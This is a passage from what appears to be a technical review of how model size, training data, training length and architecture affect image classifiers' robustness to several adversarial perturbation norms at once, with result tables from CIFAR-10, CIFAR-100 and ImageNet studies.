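Model size alone could therefore cause a gap. These tasks were built to have that property, so they don't show whether the same is true for photographs. Nakkiran's proofs cover only l-infinity noise. The closest result for unions of noise types is Tramèr and Boneh's finding that, in some settings, resisting both types takes more than a weighted sum.

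### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that applies to many kinds of data and network. It concerns the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a network's output can change per unit of l2 change in the input. A low $L$ means that small perturbations have small effects. If a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy training examples of $d$ values each more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

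$$L\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the examples, but about $nd$ are needed to fit them with a small $L$.

The proof is a counting argument. In the high-dimensional distributions that the theorem covers, a smooth function's outputs cluster tightly around their average, so the chance that one particular function fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions. For any of them to fit, $p$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$, which is the same inequality rearranged.

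Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Madry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law suggests that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters, if digits effectively vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any robust network had in 2021. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

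The uncertainty about effective dimension matters just as much for CIFAR-10. If $d$ is the full 3,072 values per picture, $nd$ is about 154 million, which is more than the 36 million parameters of a WideResNet-28-10 but less than the 267 million of a WideResNet-70-16. If the effective dimension is a hundred times lower, even a ResNet-18 has more than enough parameters. The law also depends on the type of data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker bound for arbitrary distributions. This bound lacks the factor $d$, so about $n$ parameters may be enough.

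A larger problem is that the law concerns fitting the training examples. Tramèr and Boneh's joint CIFAR-10 networks already labelled every attacked training picture correctly and failed only on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke called the link to robust accuracy on new examples a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves a partial link for l2 perturbations. Its general bound on $L$ grows with the amount of data as $n^{1/d}$, which is only about 1.004 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, so the bound is of little use for a dataset of this kind. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), which is also about memorising a training set, shows that the number of parameters needed grows with the ratio of the perturbation budget to the distance between classes, and that robustness at small budgets requires no extra parameters.

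None of these results compares a joint model with a specialist, and a rough calculation shows that the law is of little use for that comparison. One way to resist perturbations in all three norms is to resist every l2 perturbation up to a radius that covers them. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, l-infinity perturbations have an l2 size of at most 1.74, and l1 perturbations have an l2 size of at most $\sqrt{12}\approx 3.46$, reached by changing twelve values from 0 to 1. The l2 radius needed to cover l1 perturbations alone, 3.46, is therefore enough to cover all three types. By this measure, a joint model needs no more parameters than an l1 specialist, though it would take experiments to establish whether it needs more in practice.

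### Union accuracy rises, and so does the gap

Croce and Hein made the widest set of comparisons. They took l-infinity specialists trained by other groups and fine-tuned each with E-AT for three epochs. They tested every network on 1,000 images. In the table, the relative gap is the gap as a share of the specialist's accuracy, and the parameter counts are approximate.

| Network | Parameters | Extra pictures | l-infinity, specialist | l-infinity, joint | Union, joint | Gap | Relative gap |
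|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 million | No | 50.9% | 46.0% | 43.4% | 7.5 points | 14.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 185 million | No | 56.6% | 49.3% | 46.2% | 10.4 points | 18.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Carmon | 36 million | Yes | 59.1% | 52.6% | 48.7% | 10.4 points | 17.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Gowal | 36 million | Yes | 62.9% | 53.9% | 50.1% | 12.8 points | 20.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal | 267 million | Yes | 65.6% | 54.3% | 51.2% | 14.4 points | 22.0% |

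Union accuracy rises by 7.8 points from the first row to the last, but the specialist's accuracy rises by 14.7, so the gap nearly doubles. The gap also widens when measured as a ratio of errors. The joint ResNet-50 makes 1.15 times as many errors as its specialist, and the joint WideResNet-70-16 makes 1.42 times as many. The smaller ResNet-18 from the previous section fits the pattern, with a gap of 5.9 points, or 12%.

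Nearly all of the widening comes from l-infinity accuracy lost during fine-tuning, which is 4.9 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.3 for the WideResNet-70-16. The rest of the gap comes from images that the model classifies correctly under l-infinity perturbations but not under another type, and it is similar for both models (2.6 and 3.1 points).

The rows are ordered by specialist accuracy, which the gap tracks more closely than it tracks model size. The WideResNet-34-20 has five times as many parameters as Carmon and colleagues' network, yet both have a gap of 10.4 points. The smaller network has the higher union accuracy, presumably because of its extra training images.

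Only the last two rows come close to isolating size. Gowal and colleagues trained both specialists with extra pictures. A sevenfold increase in parameters adds 2.7 points to the specialist's accuracy and 1.1 to the joint model's. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the same two networks and tested them on all 10,000 pictures with the full AutoAttack, whereas Croce and Hein used two of its four attacks. With E-AT, union accuracy again rose by 1.1 points, from 50.5% to 51.6%. With RAMP, it rose by 0.4 points, from 52.9% to 53.3%, but the larger network's l-infinity accuracy was lower (54.7%, against 55.9%). The 0.4-point gain is smaller than RAMP's typical variation between training runs on a ResNet-18. The 52.9% may also be unreliable, because it comes from one of the two WideResNet-28-10 results with identical l-infinity and l2 accuracies.

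Jiang and Singh's results don't support their claim that RAMP helps more as the model becomes larger. RAMP's lead over E-AT is 1.7 points on both the ResNet-50 and the WideResNet-70-16, and it is largest on one of the mid-sized networks.

### What three epochs can and cannot show

The specialists in the table had far more training than the joint models. Gowal and colleagues trained a network extensively for robustness to l-infinity noise, and three epochs of E-AT then fine-tuned it for joint robustness. Some of the lost l-infinity accuracy may reflect the brief fine-tuning, and a larger, more carefully trained specialist has more l-infinity accuracy to lose.

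In another experiment, Croce and Hein took a WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues had trained against l2 noise and fine-tuned it against l-infinity noise alone, again for three epochs. It reached 58.5%, which is 7.1 points below the fully trained l-infinity specialist, even though it didn't have to stay robust to any other norm. Fine-tuning the same l2 network with E-AT gave a union accuracy of 49.7%. So when the specialist and the joint model start from the same weights and are both fine-tuned for three epochs, the gap is 8.8 points, well below the 14.4 in the table.

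The same comparison is possible for a ResNet-18 that began as an l1 specialist. Three epochs of l-infinity training gave 44.2% accuracy, and three of E-AT gave a union accuracy of 40.1%, a gap of 4.1 points. With this control, the gap still widens, but by less, from 9% of the specialist's accuracy for the ResNet-18 to 15% for the larger network. Size is not the only difference between the two networks, since the ResNet-18 started from l1 robustness without extra images and the larger network started from l2 robustness with them.

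On ImageNet, Croce and Hein fine-tuned three networks for one epoch each, with perturbation budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1. All three have about 22 to 26 million parameters, so comparing them shows the effect of design at similar size. Two, DeiT-S and XCiT-S, are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. At these budgets l1 perturbations are the hardest to resist, so the benchmark is a network trained only against l1.

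| Network | l1 specialist | Union, joint | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 23.1% | 5.6 points | 20% |
| DeiT-S | 30.1% | 23.6% | 6.5 points | 22% |
| XCiT-S | 33.9% | 26.7% | 7.2 points | 21% |

Better designs raise both accuracies by about the same proportion, so the absolute gap grows while the relative gap stays about the same, even though capacity hasn't changed. A better fine-tuning method had a larger effect. In Jiang and Singh's tests on XCiT-S, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for E-AT.

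Networks trained jointly from the start avoid the problem of brief fine-tuning. The cleanest size comparison for such networks comes from the optimiser tests of Yan and colleagues, whose WideResNet-34-10 has about four times as many parameters as their ResNet-18. In these tests, which used 50,000 images, the gap between the joint model and its specialist was wider on the larger network with all three optimisers tried on both. With SGD, the larger joint model was 2.7 points worse than the smaller one. In Croce and Hein's from-scratch results, the gap was about the same on both of their networks.

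Larger networks can also fail for reasons unrelated to capacity. Yan and colleagues trained two vision transformers, ViT-B with 85.7 million parameters and ViT-L with 303.1 million. When they trained ViT-L against l-infinity noise with AdamW, its final weights did little better than guessing, but the same network stayed considerably robust when trained with Muon. A poor result from one large network trained with one optimiser is therefore weak evidence about what networks of that size can do.

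Meanwhile, the specialists have continued to improve. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported CIFAR-10 accuracies of 74.97% under l-infinity noise and 86.06% under l2 noise, each from a separately trained ViT-L. Model size contributed little. With training fixed at 2,000 epochs, going from ViT-B to ViT-L raised l-infinity accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%. Training ViT-L for 10,000 epochs raised it to 74.97%. The best l-infinity specialist is now 21.7 points ahead of RAMP's 53.3%, mostly because of unequal training, as nobody appears to have trained a joint model to a comparable extent.

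### A billion parameters trained against one norm

The largest experiment on model size, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), trained only against l-infinity noise. Its framework, AdvXL, reduces the computation needed for adversarial training enough to make it practical for very large networks. Training starts with shrunken images and attacks of one or two steps, then finishes with a much shorter stage of full-sized images and three-step attacks. Most web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to its caption.

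Their largest network, ViT-g, has about a billion parameters and trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned pictures, as well as ImageNet. They tested it with AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet pictures:

| Perturbation type | Budget | Best earlier l-infinity specialist | ViT-H | ViT-g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 4/255 | 59.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| l2 | 2 | 56.2% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
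| l1 | 75 | 33.8% | 46.0% | 46.7% |

The third column lists the best earlier result for each norm, which came from two networks of about 200 million parameters. ViT-g beats these results by 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points, even though it was never trained on l2 or l1 noise.

Little of this comes from size alone. ViT-g beats ViT-H, a smaller network trained on the same images, by only 1.2 points on l-infinity, 0.6 on l2 and 0.7 on l1. Wang and colleagues also trained three sizes of network on ImageNet's 1.28 million images and measured accuracy under a 20-step l-infinity attack. ViT-B scored 52.5%, ViT-L 54.7% and ViT-H 54.9%. On a dataset ten times larger, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 2.2 points instead of 0.2, so the largest networks seem to need more images to benefit from their size. These tests covered only l-infinity attacks, so they don't show how size alone affects l2 or l1 accuracy.

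The l2 and l1 results measure how well robustness to one perturbation type carries over to others (transfer). They don't measure the robustness gap, because AdvXL includes neither a joint model nor an l1 or l2 specialist. A billion-parameter network trained against l1 perturbations would probably reach an l1 accuracy well above 46.7%. A joint model of the same size could fall short of that specialist by as much as a small joint model falls short of a small specialist, or by more.

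Before fine-tuning, Croce and Hein's l-infinity specialists on CIFAR-10 had almost no l1 robustness at any size, from 5.0% for the ResNet-50 to 8.1% for the WideResNet-70-16. Three epochs of l1 training raised the WideResNet-70-16 to 70.2%, so its poor transfer was almost no guide to how much l1 robustness it could gain. Good transfer would be an equally poor guide to how much robustness a joint model has to give up.

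Scale also raised l1 accuracy by about as much as l-infinity accuracy, so the gap between them barely narrowed. The ConvNeXt-L network that held the earlier l2 and l1 records scored 59.4% on l-infinity and 33.8% on l1, a difference of 25.6 points. For ViT-g the difference is 24.3. L2 accuracy moved closer to l-infinity accuracy, from 3.2 points behind to 0.6. The l1 budget of 75 is small compared with the 255 that Croce and Hein used on ImageNet. At that larger budget, models trained only for l-infinity robustness scored between 0% and 3.1% before fine-tuning.

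Wang and colleagues do not report union accuracy. Based on the three separate accuracies, ViT-g's union accuracy could be between 0% and 46.7%, though errors overlap heavily in most published results, which would put it near the top of that range. Measuring it would require no new training, since the weights of both networks are available from the project's code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). Testing the gap at this size would also require a joint model and an l1 specialist, and nobody appears to have trained either.

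### Separate capacity for each norm

If perturbation types compete for the same parameters, giving each type some parameters of its own might help more than enlarging the whole network. A mixture of experts does this. Some of its layers have several versions, called experts, and a small component called a router picks one for each input, so the network can have more parameters without using all of them on every image.

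*Robust CurveMoE* applies this design to robustness against several norms. Zhang and Wang, who developed it, build the experts from two specialists of the same design:

1. Train one network against l1 noise, with final weights $\theta_1$, and another against l-infinity noise, with final weights $\theta_\infty$.
2. Connect them with a curve of intermediate networks, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\,\theta_\infty$$

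3. Keep the two ends fixed and train only $\omega$, which sets the bend of the curve. For each batch, pick a random $t$ and train that network against all three norms with MSD. To save time, update only the 30% of the values in $\omega$ with the largest gradients at the start.
4. Sample networks along the curve and find each one's accuracy under its weakest norm. Discard any that fall more than two points below the best.
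5. From the rest, choose the best network on unaltered pictures and the best under each of the three norms. These four supply the experts.
6. Find the three layers most sensitive to attacks. Keep four versions of each, one from each chosen network, and add a router. All other layers come from a single network on the curve.
7. Fine-tune the experts and routers and leave the shared layers unchanged.

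The curve is useful because its networks are robust to different types of perturbation. Networks near each end are the most robust to the type associated with that end, while l2 accuracy peaks between the ends.

Zhang and Wang tested the method with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, which has the same image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and with a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used the standard budgets for CIFAR-100 and AdvXL's budgets for ImageNet-100. Their baselines were MSD and ERMC, an earlier method that also builds a curve between specialists but keeps only one network from it.

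| Dataset and method | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MSD | 17.63% | 33.16% | 24.85% | 15.21% |
| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 18.32% | 35.90% | 17.42% | 15.86% |
| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 19.71% | 36.48% | 28.40% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 38.20% | 49.80% | 62.10% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 40.46% | 50.68% | 42.18% | 37.52% |
| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 41.96% | 54.34% | 67.62% | 39.65% |

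Robust CurveMoE has the best result in every column, so it did not gain robustness to one norm by losing robustness to another. Using experts in five layers instead of three raised union accuracy further, to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on ImageNet-100, but using them in seven layers lowered it slightly. This suggests that separate capacity helps up to a point.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. Robust CurveMoE has more parameters than an ordinary network of the same design, and it also starts from two fully trained specialists. Zhang and Wang don't compare it with an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, or with any network trained with E-AT or RAMP. They also don't list the specialists' accuracies beside the union results, so readers can't tell from the tables how much of the robustness gap the experts closed.

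An attacker can also target the router. Jiang and Singh raise a similar objection to earlier systems that combine several models, because those depend on correctly recognising the type of attack. Zhang and Wang tested this with l-infinity noise that steers an image to the l1 expert and makes that expert misclassify it. Accuracy fell to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100. Step 4 limits the damage by removing lopsided experts. When they relaxed its limit from two points to ten, accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose to 47.53% under AutoAttack's l-infinity noise but fell to 15.67% under the steering attack, so a standard evaluation would have favoured the more vulnerable network.

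The steering attack uses l-infinity noise, so its successes should also count against union accuracy. If the figures describe the whole network at the usual l-infinity budget, its true union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is at most 14.58%. That is lower than the 18.23% measured with AutoAttack and lower than both baselines, which have no router to attack. On ImageNet-100, its union accuracy would be at most 38.18%, no more than 0.7 points above ERMC.

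## Do more data, longer training and better initialisation narrow the gap?

Larger networks raised union accuracy but usually raised the specialists' accuracy by more. Many of the best networks of both kinds were trained on extra pictures, so a shortage of data is another possible cause of the gap. The joint CIFAR-10 networks of Tramèr and Boneh fit this explanation, since they were perfect on their training pictures and failed only on new ones.

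### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt and colleagues studied the need for data in an artificial distribution with two classes. An example with label $y$ (+1 or −1) has $d$ features,

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed list of numbers with length $\sqrt d$, $z$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ is of the order of $d^{1/4}$. The learner has to work out $\theta$ from $n$ examples. A single example is enough to label 99% of unaltered inputs correctly. But to resist l-infinity noise of size $\epsilon$, every learner needs at least about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, whatever its algorithm or model, and about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ are enough.

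Suppose there are 3,072 features, every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, $\sigma$ is 4 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. A learner with one example can multiply its features by its label and use the results as weights. The sign of the weighted sum of a new input's features is then right for more than 99% of unaltered inputs. But the weights are mostly noise, and an l-infinity attacker can push every feature against its weight at once. That moves the sum by about 5,000, which is more than its average of 3,072, so accuracy falls to about 2%. Averaging ten examples instead cancels much of the noise and raises accuracy under attack above 99%.

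An l1 attack does little harm on this distribution. Even with one training example, the largest weight is only about 16, so an l1 budget of 12 moves the sum by at most about 200. A joint model therefore needs no more examples than a model trained only for l-infinity robustness. A shortage of data lowers both models' accuracy without creating a gap between them. Schmidt and colleagues proved their results only for l-infinity noise and left other perturbation types to later work.

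Too little data could still cause a gap if the specialists had easy-to-learn features that a joint model can't use. This would happen in Tramèr and Boneh's distribution if we added features that survive both kinds of noise but take many examples to learn. The gap would be wide with few examples and disappear with enough.

MNIST may have a mild version of this problem. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second distribution, whose features are nearly black or white. They proved that classifiers based on a weighted sum need many examples to resist l-infinity noise on this distribution, but that rounding each feature first removes the need. Rounding also reduced the amount of data needed on real MNIST digits. However, it lowered l2 accuracy in the experiments of Schott and colleagues, so a model that must resist both l-infinity and l2 noise has to avoid this way of saving data, which is available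 to a model that only has to resist l-infinity noise.

### Robust overfitting and generated pictures

On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide ResNet against l-infinity attacks. It fitted the attacked training images completely but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. They suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

Longer training on the same pictures can reduce accuracy under attack on new pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this in 2020 as robust overfitting. The drop comes late in training, while the training loss keeps falling and accuracy on unaltered pictures holds steady. It also affects joint models, including the wide network that Yan and colleagues trained with SGD.

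Extra pictures are the most effective known remedy. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 pictures labelled by a classifier instead of people, and their WideResNet-28-10 reached about 59% against l-infinity noise. Croce and Hein's specialist of the same design, trained without extra pictures, reached 52.0%. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues replaced collected pictures with ones generated by a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step. Wang and colleagues (not the group behind AdvXL) improved the generator in 2023. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) calls the 2023 recipe arguably the most effective approach to robust overfitting so far. Later record-holders built on it, including Wu, Song and colleagues' vision transformer, which reached 74.97% in 2025.

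The 2023 recipe uses no additional real pictures to train its generator, so the generator and the classifier both learn from the original 50,000 photographs. Together they amount to one long training procedure that gets more robustness from those photographs than ordinary adversarial training does. At least part of the apparent shortage of data was therefore a weakness of the training method, and these results don't show that the photographs contain too little information.

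Huang and colleagues provide further evidence for this. They trained classifiers to produce internal features similar to a diffusion model's, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even when the classifiers were also trained on generated images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the same diffusion model had generated those images, so the improvement came from using it in a second way. They trained only against l-infinity perturbations.

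Whether a larger network helps can also depend on how much training data it has. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes networks of up to a billion parameters with certified robustness, meaning a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. As the networks grew, accuracy on unaltered pictures kept rising but certified accuracy fell, and adding generated pictures was again the remedy. A joint model that does not improve with extra parameters may also need more training pictures, though *LipNeXt* does not compare joint models with specialists.

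### Size, data and training time on MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues tested all three factors in the *MultiRobustBench* paper. They trained ResNets against four targets: l-infinity noise of 8/255, l2 noise of 0.5, a combination of l1, l2 and l-infinity noise, and perturbations limited by LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look by comparing a trained network's responses to them. For the combination, they used SAT, which picks one norm at random, with an l1 budget of about 7.8.

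They then computed each model's competitiveness ratios over the benchmark's nine perturbation types. Most of the nine were unseen attacks, meaning types that the model hadn't trained on, such as colour shifts, small displacements of pixels and elastic warping. The experiments changed one factor at a time:

- **Size:** ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, trained for 100 epochs, or 30 for the joint models.
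- **Data:** a ResNet-18 with and without a million pictures from Gowal and colleagues' diffusion model. With the extra pictures, each batch held 150 real and 350 generated ones.
- **Training time:** a ResNet-18, tested every five epochs.

| Trained against | Larger network | Generated pictures, average ratio | Generated pictures, worst-case ratio | More epochs, average ratio | More epochs, worst-case ratio |
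|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Both ratios generally lower | Higher | About the same | Higher | Lower |
| l-infinity | Both lower | Higher | About the same | Higher | Falls for 50 epochs, then flat |
| l2 | Both lower | Higher | Lower | Higher | Falls for 50 epochs, then flat |
| l1, l2 and l-infinity | Both lower | Higher | Higher | Higher | Falls for 10 epochs, then slowly |

Dai and colleagues concluded that trends in robustness to a single attack need not hold for many attacks. Their clearest example is network size. Earlier work had found that larger networks better resist the noise they train on, but in this study the two smaller ResNets had the higher ratios. Among the joint models, ResNet-34 had the best average ratio and ResNet-18 the best worst-case ratio. They suggest that larger networks overfit to the attack types used in training.

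That explanation is plausible for specialists, but it fits the joint models less well, because they train on three of the nine types. The deeper joint networks trained for only 30 epochs, so they may also have been undertrained. The result doesn't contradict the higher union accuracies that Croce and Hein found for larger networks, since those covered only the three norms used in training. Even in the LPIPS experiments, the larger networks had better worst-case ratios against colour shifts and displaced pixels.

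Training on generated pictures raised the average ratio for every training target. The LPIPS model reached 69.14, which Dai and colleagues call a record for their leaderboard. The record is doubtful because they tested their own models with weaker norm attacks than the leaderboard uses, and they warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

The average does not show losses on individual attacks. For the LPIPS model, generated pictures improved the worst-case ratio against all three norms, LPIPS and both kinds of JPEG-based attack. They lowered it significantly against colour shifts and displaced pixels, and did not help against elastic warping, which largely determined the overall worst case. Only the joint model improved in both the average and the worst case, which suggests that extra pictures help more broadly when training covers more perturbation types. However, this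 is a single comparison, and the joint model may have had more room to improve because its training schedule was shorter.

The effect of longer training on the worst case is partly an artifact of the measure. An untrained network is right about 10% of the time under any attack, by chance. If the specialist for a very strong attack reaches only 20%, the ratio of the untrained network's accuracy to the specialist's is 50%. That ratio then falls sharply as the network learns features that this attack can exploit, even while its accuracy improves against nearly every other attack. Dai and colleagues give a similar explanation for the early fall.

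The LPIPS model also showed some ordinary overfitting. After about 100 epochs, it became worse against LPIPS attacks but kept improving against most unseen attacks. Its ratio against elastic warping fell throughout training. Adding elastic warping to the training attacks made little difference to these curves, so its absence from training alone doesn't explain the fall.

### Pre-training, augmentation and schedule on ImageNet

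*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) gives exact figures for each norm as it improves a training recipe step by step. All the networks train only against l-infinity noise of 4/255, so the l2 noise of 2 and l1 noise of 75 used in testing are unseen attacks. The tests run AutoAttack on 5,000 images.

The first version of the recipe uses 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, with random cropping as the only augmentation (random alteration of the training pictures). The second starts from a network already trained to classify unaltered ImageNet pictures. The third adds heavy augmentation, which also blends pictures, pastes parts of one into another, erases patches and distorts colours and shapes. The last extends training to 300 epochs.

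They also changed the stem, the part of a network that first processes the image. A standard ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, cuts the image into separate squares of 4 by 4 pixels, while a standard vision transformer uses squares of 16 by 16. A convolutional stem replaces this step with several layers of small overlapping filters. It adds 0.1% to the parameters of ConvNeXt-T and 3.3% to those of ViT-S. Both models have fewer than 30 million parameters. Each cell below lists accuracy in per cent under l-infinity, l2 and l1 noise, in that order.

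| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, cropping only | 37.1 / 28.9 / 8.8 | 37.6 / 40.2 / 18.6 | 31.8 / 35.5 / 15.1 | 34.4 / 39.2 / 20.4 |
| Plus clean pre-training | 41.6 / 42.4 / 18.9 | 42.2 / 42.4 / 19.7 | 39.1 / 34.5 / 12.6 | 44.3 / 47.1 / 23.2 |
| Plus heavy augmentation | 46.5 / 38.1 / 14.9 | 47.5 / 47.8 / 24.6 | 39.2 / 37.3 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 47.1 / 25.9 |
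| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 / 38.0 / 14.9 | 49.5 / 48.4 / 24.5 | 44.0 / 37.5 / 15.1 | 48.1 / 50.4 / 26.7 |

For the standard ConvNeXt-T, clean pre-training adds 4.5 points of accuracy against l-infinity, the perturbation type used in training, 13.5 against l2 and 10.1 against l1. Adding heavy augmentation raises l-infinity accuracy by a further 4.9 points but lowers l2 and l1 accuracy by about 4 points each. Extending training from 50 to 300 epochs adds 2.1 points against l-infinity and leaves l2 and l1 accuracy unchanged. Measuring only l-infinity accuracy would make the three changes look similarly useful, although only pre-training improves robustness to all three norms.

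A convolutional stem improves robustness to the unseen norms, l2 and l1, and changes how much augmentation and pre-training help. With the final recipe, ConvNeXt-T reaches 48.4% against l2 and 24.5% against l1 with the convolutional stem, compared with 38.0% and 14.9% without it. L-infinity accuracy differs by only 0.9 points. Heavy augmentation hurt the standard version on the unseen norms, but it adds about 5 points on each when the network has a convolutional stem. Pre-training helps much less with this stem, adding only 2.2 points against l2 and 1.1 against l1. A randomly initialised network with the convolutional stem is almost as robust to the unseen norms as a pre-trained network with the standard stem, so pre-training and the convolutional stem may be fixing the same weakness.

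The standard ViT-S gains robustness mainly against l-infinity, the norm used in training. Clean pre-training raises its l-infinity accuracy by 7.3 points but lowers l2 accuracy by 1.0 and l1 accuracy by 2.5. From the first row to the last, the full recipe adds 12.2 points against l-infinity, 2.0 against l2 and nothing against l1. With a convolutional stem, a few small filters at the start of the network, the same steps add 13.7 points against l-infinity, 11.2 against l2 and 6.3 against l1. The stem can therefore determine whether a better recipe helps against all three norms or mainly the one used in training.

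The pattern is less consistent for larger networks. On ViT-B, with about 87 million parameters, the convolutional stem raised l-infinity and l2 accuracy by more than 2 points each but lowered l1 accuracy from 33.1% to 31.2%. Extending the training of ConvNeXt-B from 50 to 250 epochs raised l-infinity accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered l2 and l1 accuracy by about a point each, while the same extension improved ViT-B's accuracy on all three norms. Longer training therefore reliably improved accuracy only for l-infinity, the norm used in training.

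The pre-training used the same ImageNet pictures as the adversarial training, so none of these steps added photographs to the dataset. Singh and colleagues also tried starting from networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, which changed L-infinity accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. At least for that norm, the benefit came from starting with a network that already classified unaltered pictures well, and the extra pictures did not add to it.

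All these networks were trained only against l-infinity attacks, so their l2 and l1 accuracies, like AdvXL's, measure transfer to other norms, not the robustness gap. Singh and colleagues did not train a joint model, so they did not test whether pre-training and the new stem make it easier to combine robustness to different norms.

### Sample size in two recent studies

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. It tests them with six groups of attacks, including random colour changes, geometric masks laid over the pictures, common corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style. It measures the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly labelled pictures that a model mislabels once they are altered.

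On average, models with ten times as much data had a success rate 3.2 points lower. But models with more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors at once, with $n$ training pictures and $p$ parameters, they got

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10} n - 12.53\log_{10} p$$

Ten times as much data then lowers the rate by about half a point, while ten times as many parameters lower it by 12.5 points. Over the study's whole range of dataset sizes, data alone accounts for about 2 points. The choice of pictures seems to matter more than their number. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures, and models trained on about 155 times as many nearly matched it.

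This is weak evidence about the robustness gap. The 36 models differ in design, training method, size and data, so the formula describes a correlation. The attacks do not search for the worst perturbation within a norm bound, and the headline figure is an average over attack groups, which can improve while union accuracy stays the same. The study is still some evidence that ordinary training on more images will not produce broad robustness by itself.

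Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, asked when a network can fit its attacked training examples perfectly and still resist attacks on new ones. In their theoretical model, one patch of each picture carries a signal of strength $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and the others contain only noise. If the perturbation budget $\tau$ is small enough compared with the signal, and the number of examples times the square of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is large enough, the error on attacked new examples is at most

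$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big(1-\tau/\lVert\mu\rVert\big)^2\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of values per patch and $C$ is a constant. Once the budget reaches the strength of the signal, every classifier gets at least a quarter of the attacked examples wrong. Perfect training accuracy, like that of Tramèr and Boneh's joint networks, is therefore not a fault in itself. The same kind of fit can fail with few or noisy examples and work well with more or cleaner ones.

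Zhang and colleagues also trained a small transformer against l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations together. They varied the number of training images from 1,000 to 6,000 for MNIST and from 1,000 to 10,000 for CIFAR-10, and varied the signal-to-noise ratio by adding random noise to the images. Robust accuracy was lower than against a single norm, but it rose with more images and with less added noise. This is direct evidence that jointly trained models benefit from more data, at least when they have very little.

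It isn't evidence that data narrows the gap, because accuracy against a single norm rose as well. The budgets also make the MNIST test easier than it appears. The l-infinity budget is one thirtieth of the l2 budget, so an l-infinity change to all 784 pixels has an l2 size of at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{784}}{30}\approx 0.93$$

times the l2 budget. Every l-infinity perturbation is then an allowed l2 perturbation too. The theory has a related limitation. It handles other norms by converting them into a larger l2 budget, so it can't represent a conflict in which resisting one norm makes another harder to resist.

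### Giving specialists and joint models the same pictures

Testing whether more data narrows the gap would require training specialist models and a joint model with and without the same extra images, while keeping the network and training time equal. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for all three norms.

Dai and colleagues came closest to testing whether more data narrows the gap. They trained ResNet-18 specialists for l-infinity and l2 noise, and a joint ResNet-18, each with and without the same million generated pictures. But the specialists trained for 100 epochs and the joint models for 30, there was no l1 specialist with generated pictures, and the published scores combine all nine perturbation types. The competitiveness ratio also divides a joint model's accuracy by that of specialists trained without generated pictures, even when the joint model was trained with them.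 Suppose the extra pictures raise a joint model's accuracy under some attack from 45% to 50%, and the specialist's from 50% to 58%. The ratio would rise from 90 to 100, as if the joint model had caught up. If the ratio used the specialist trained with the same pictures, it would fall to 86.

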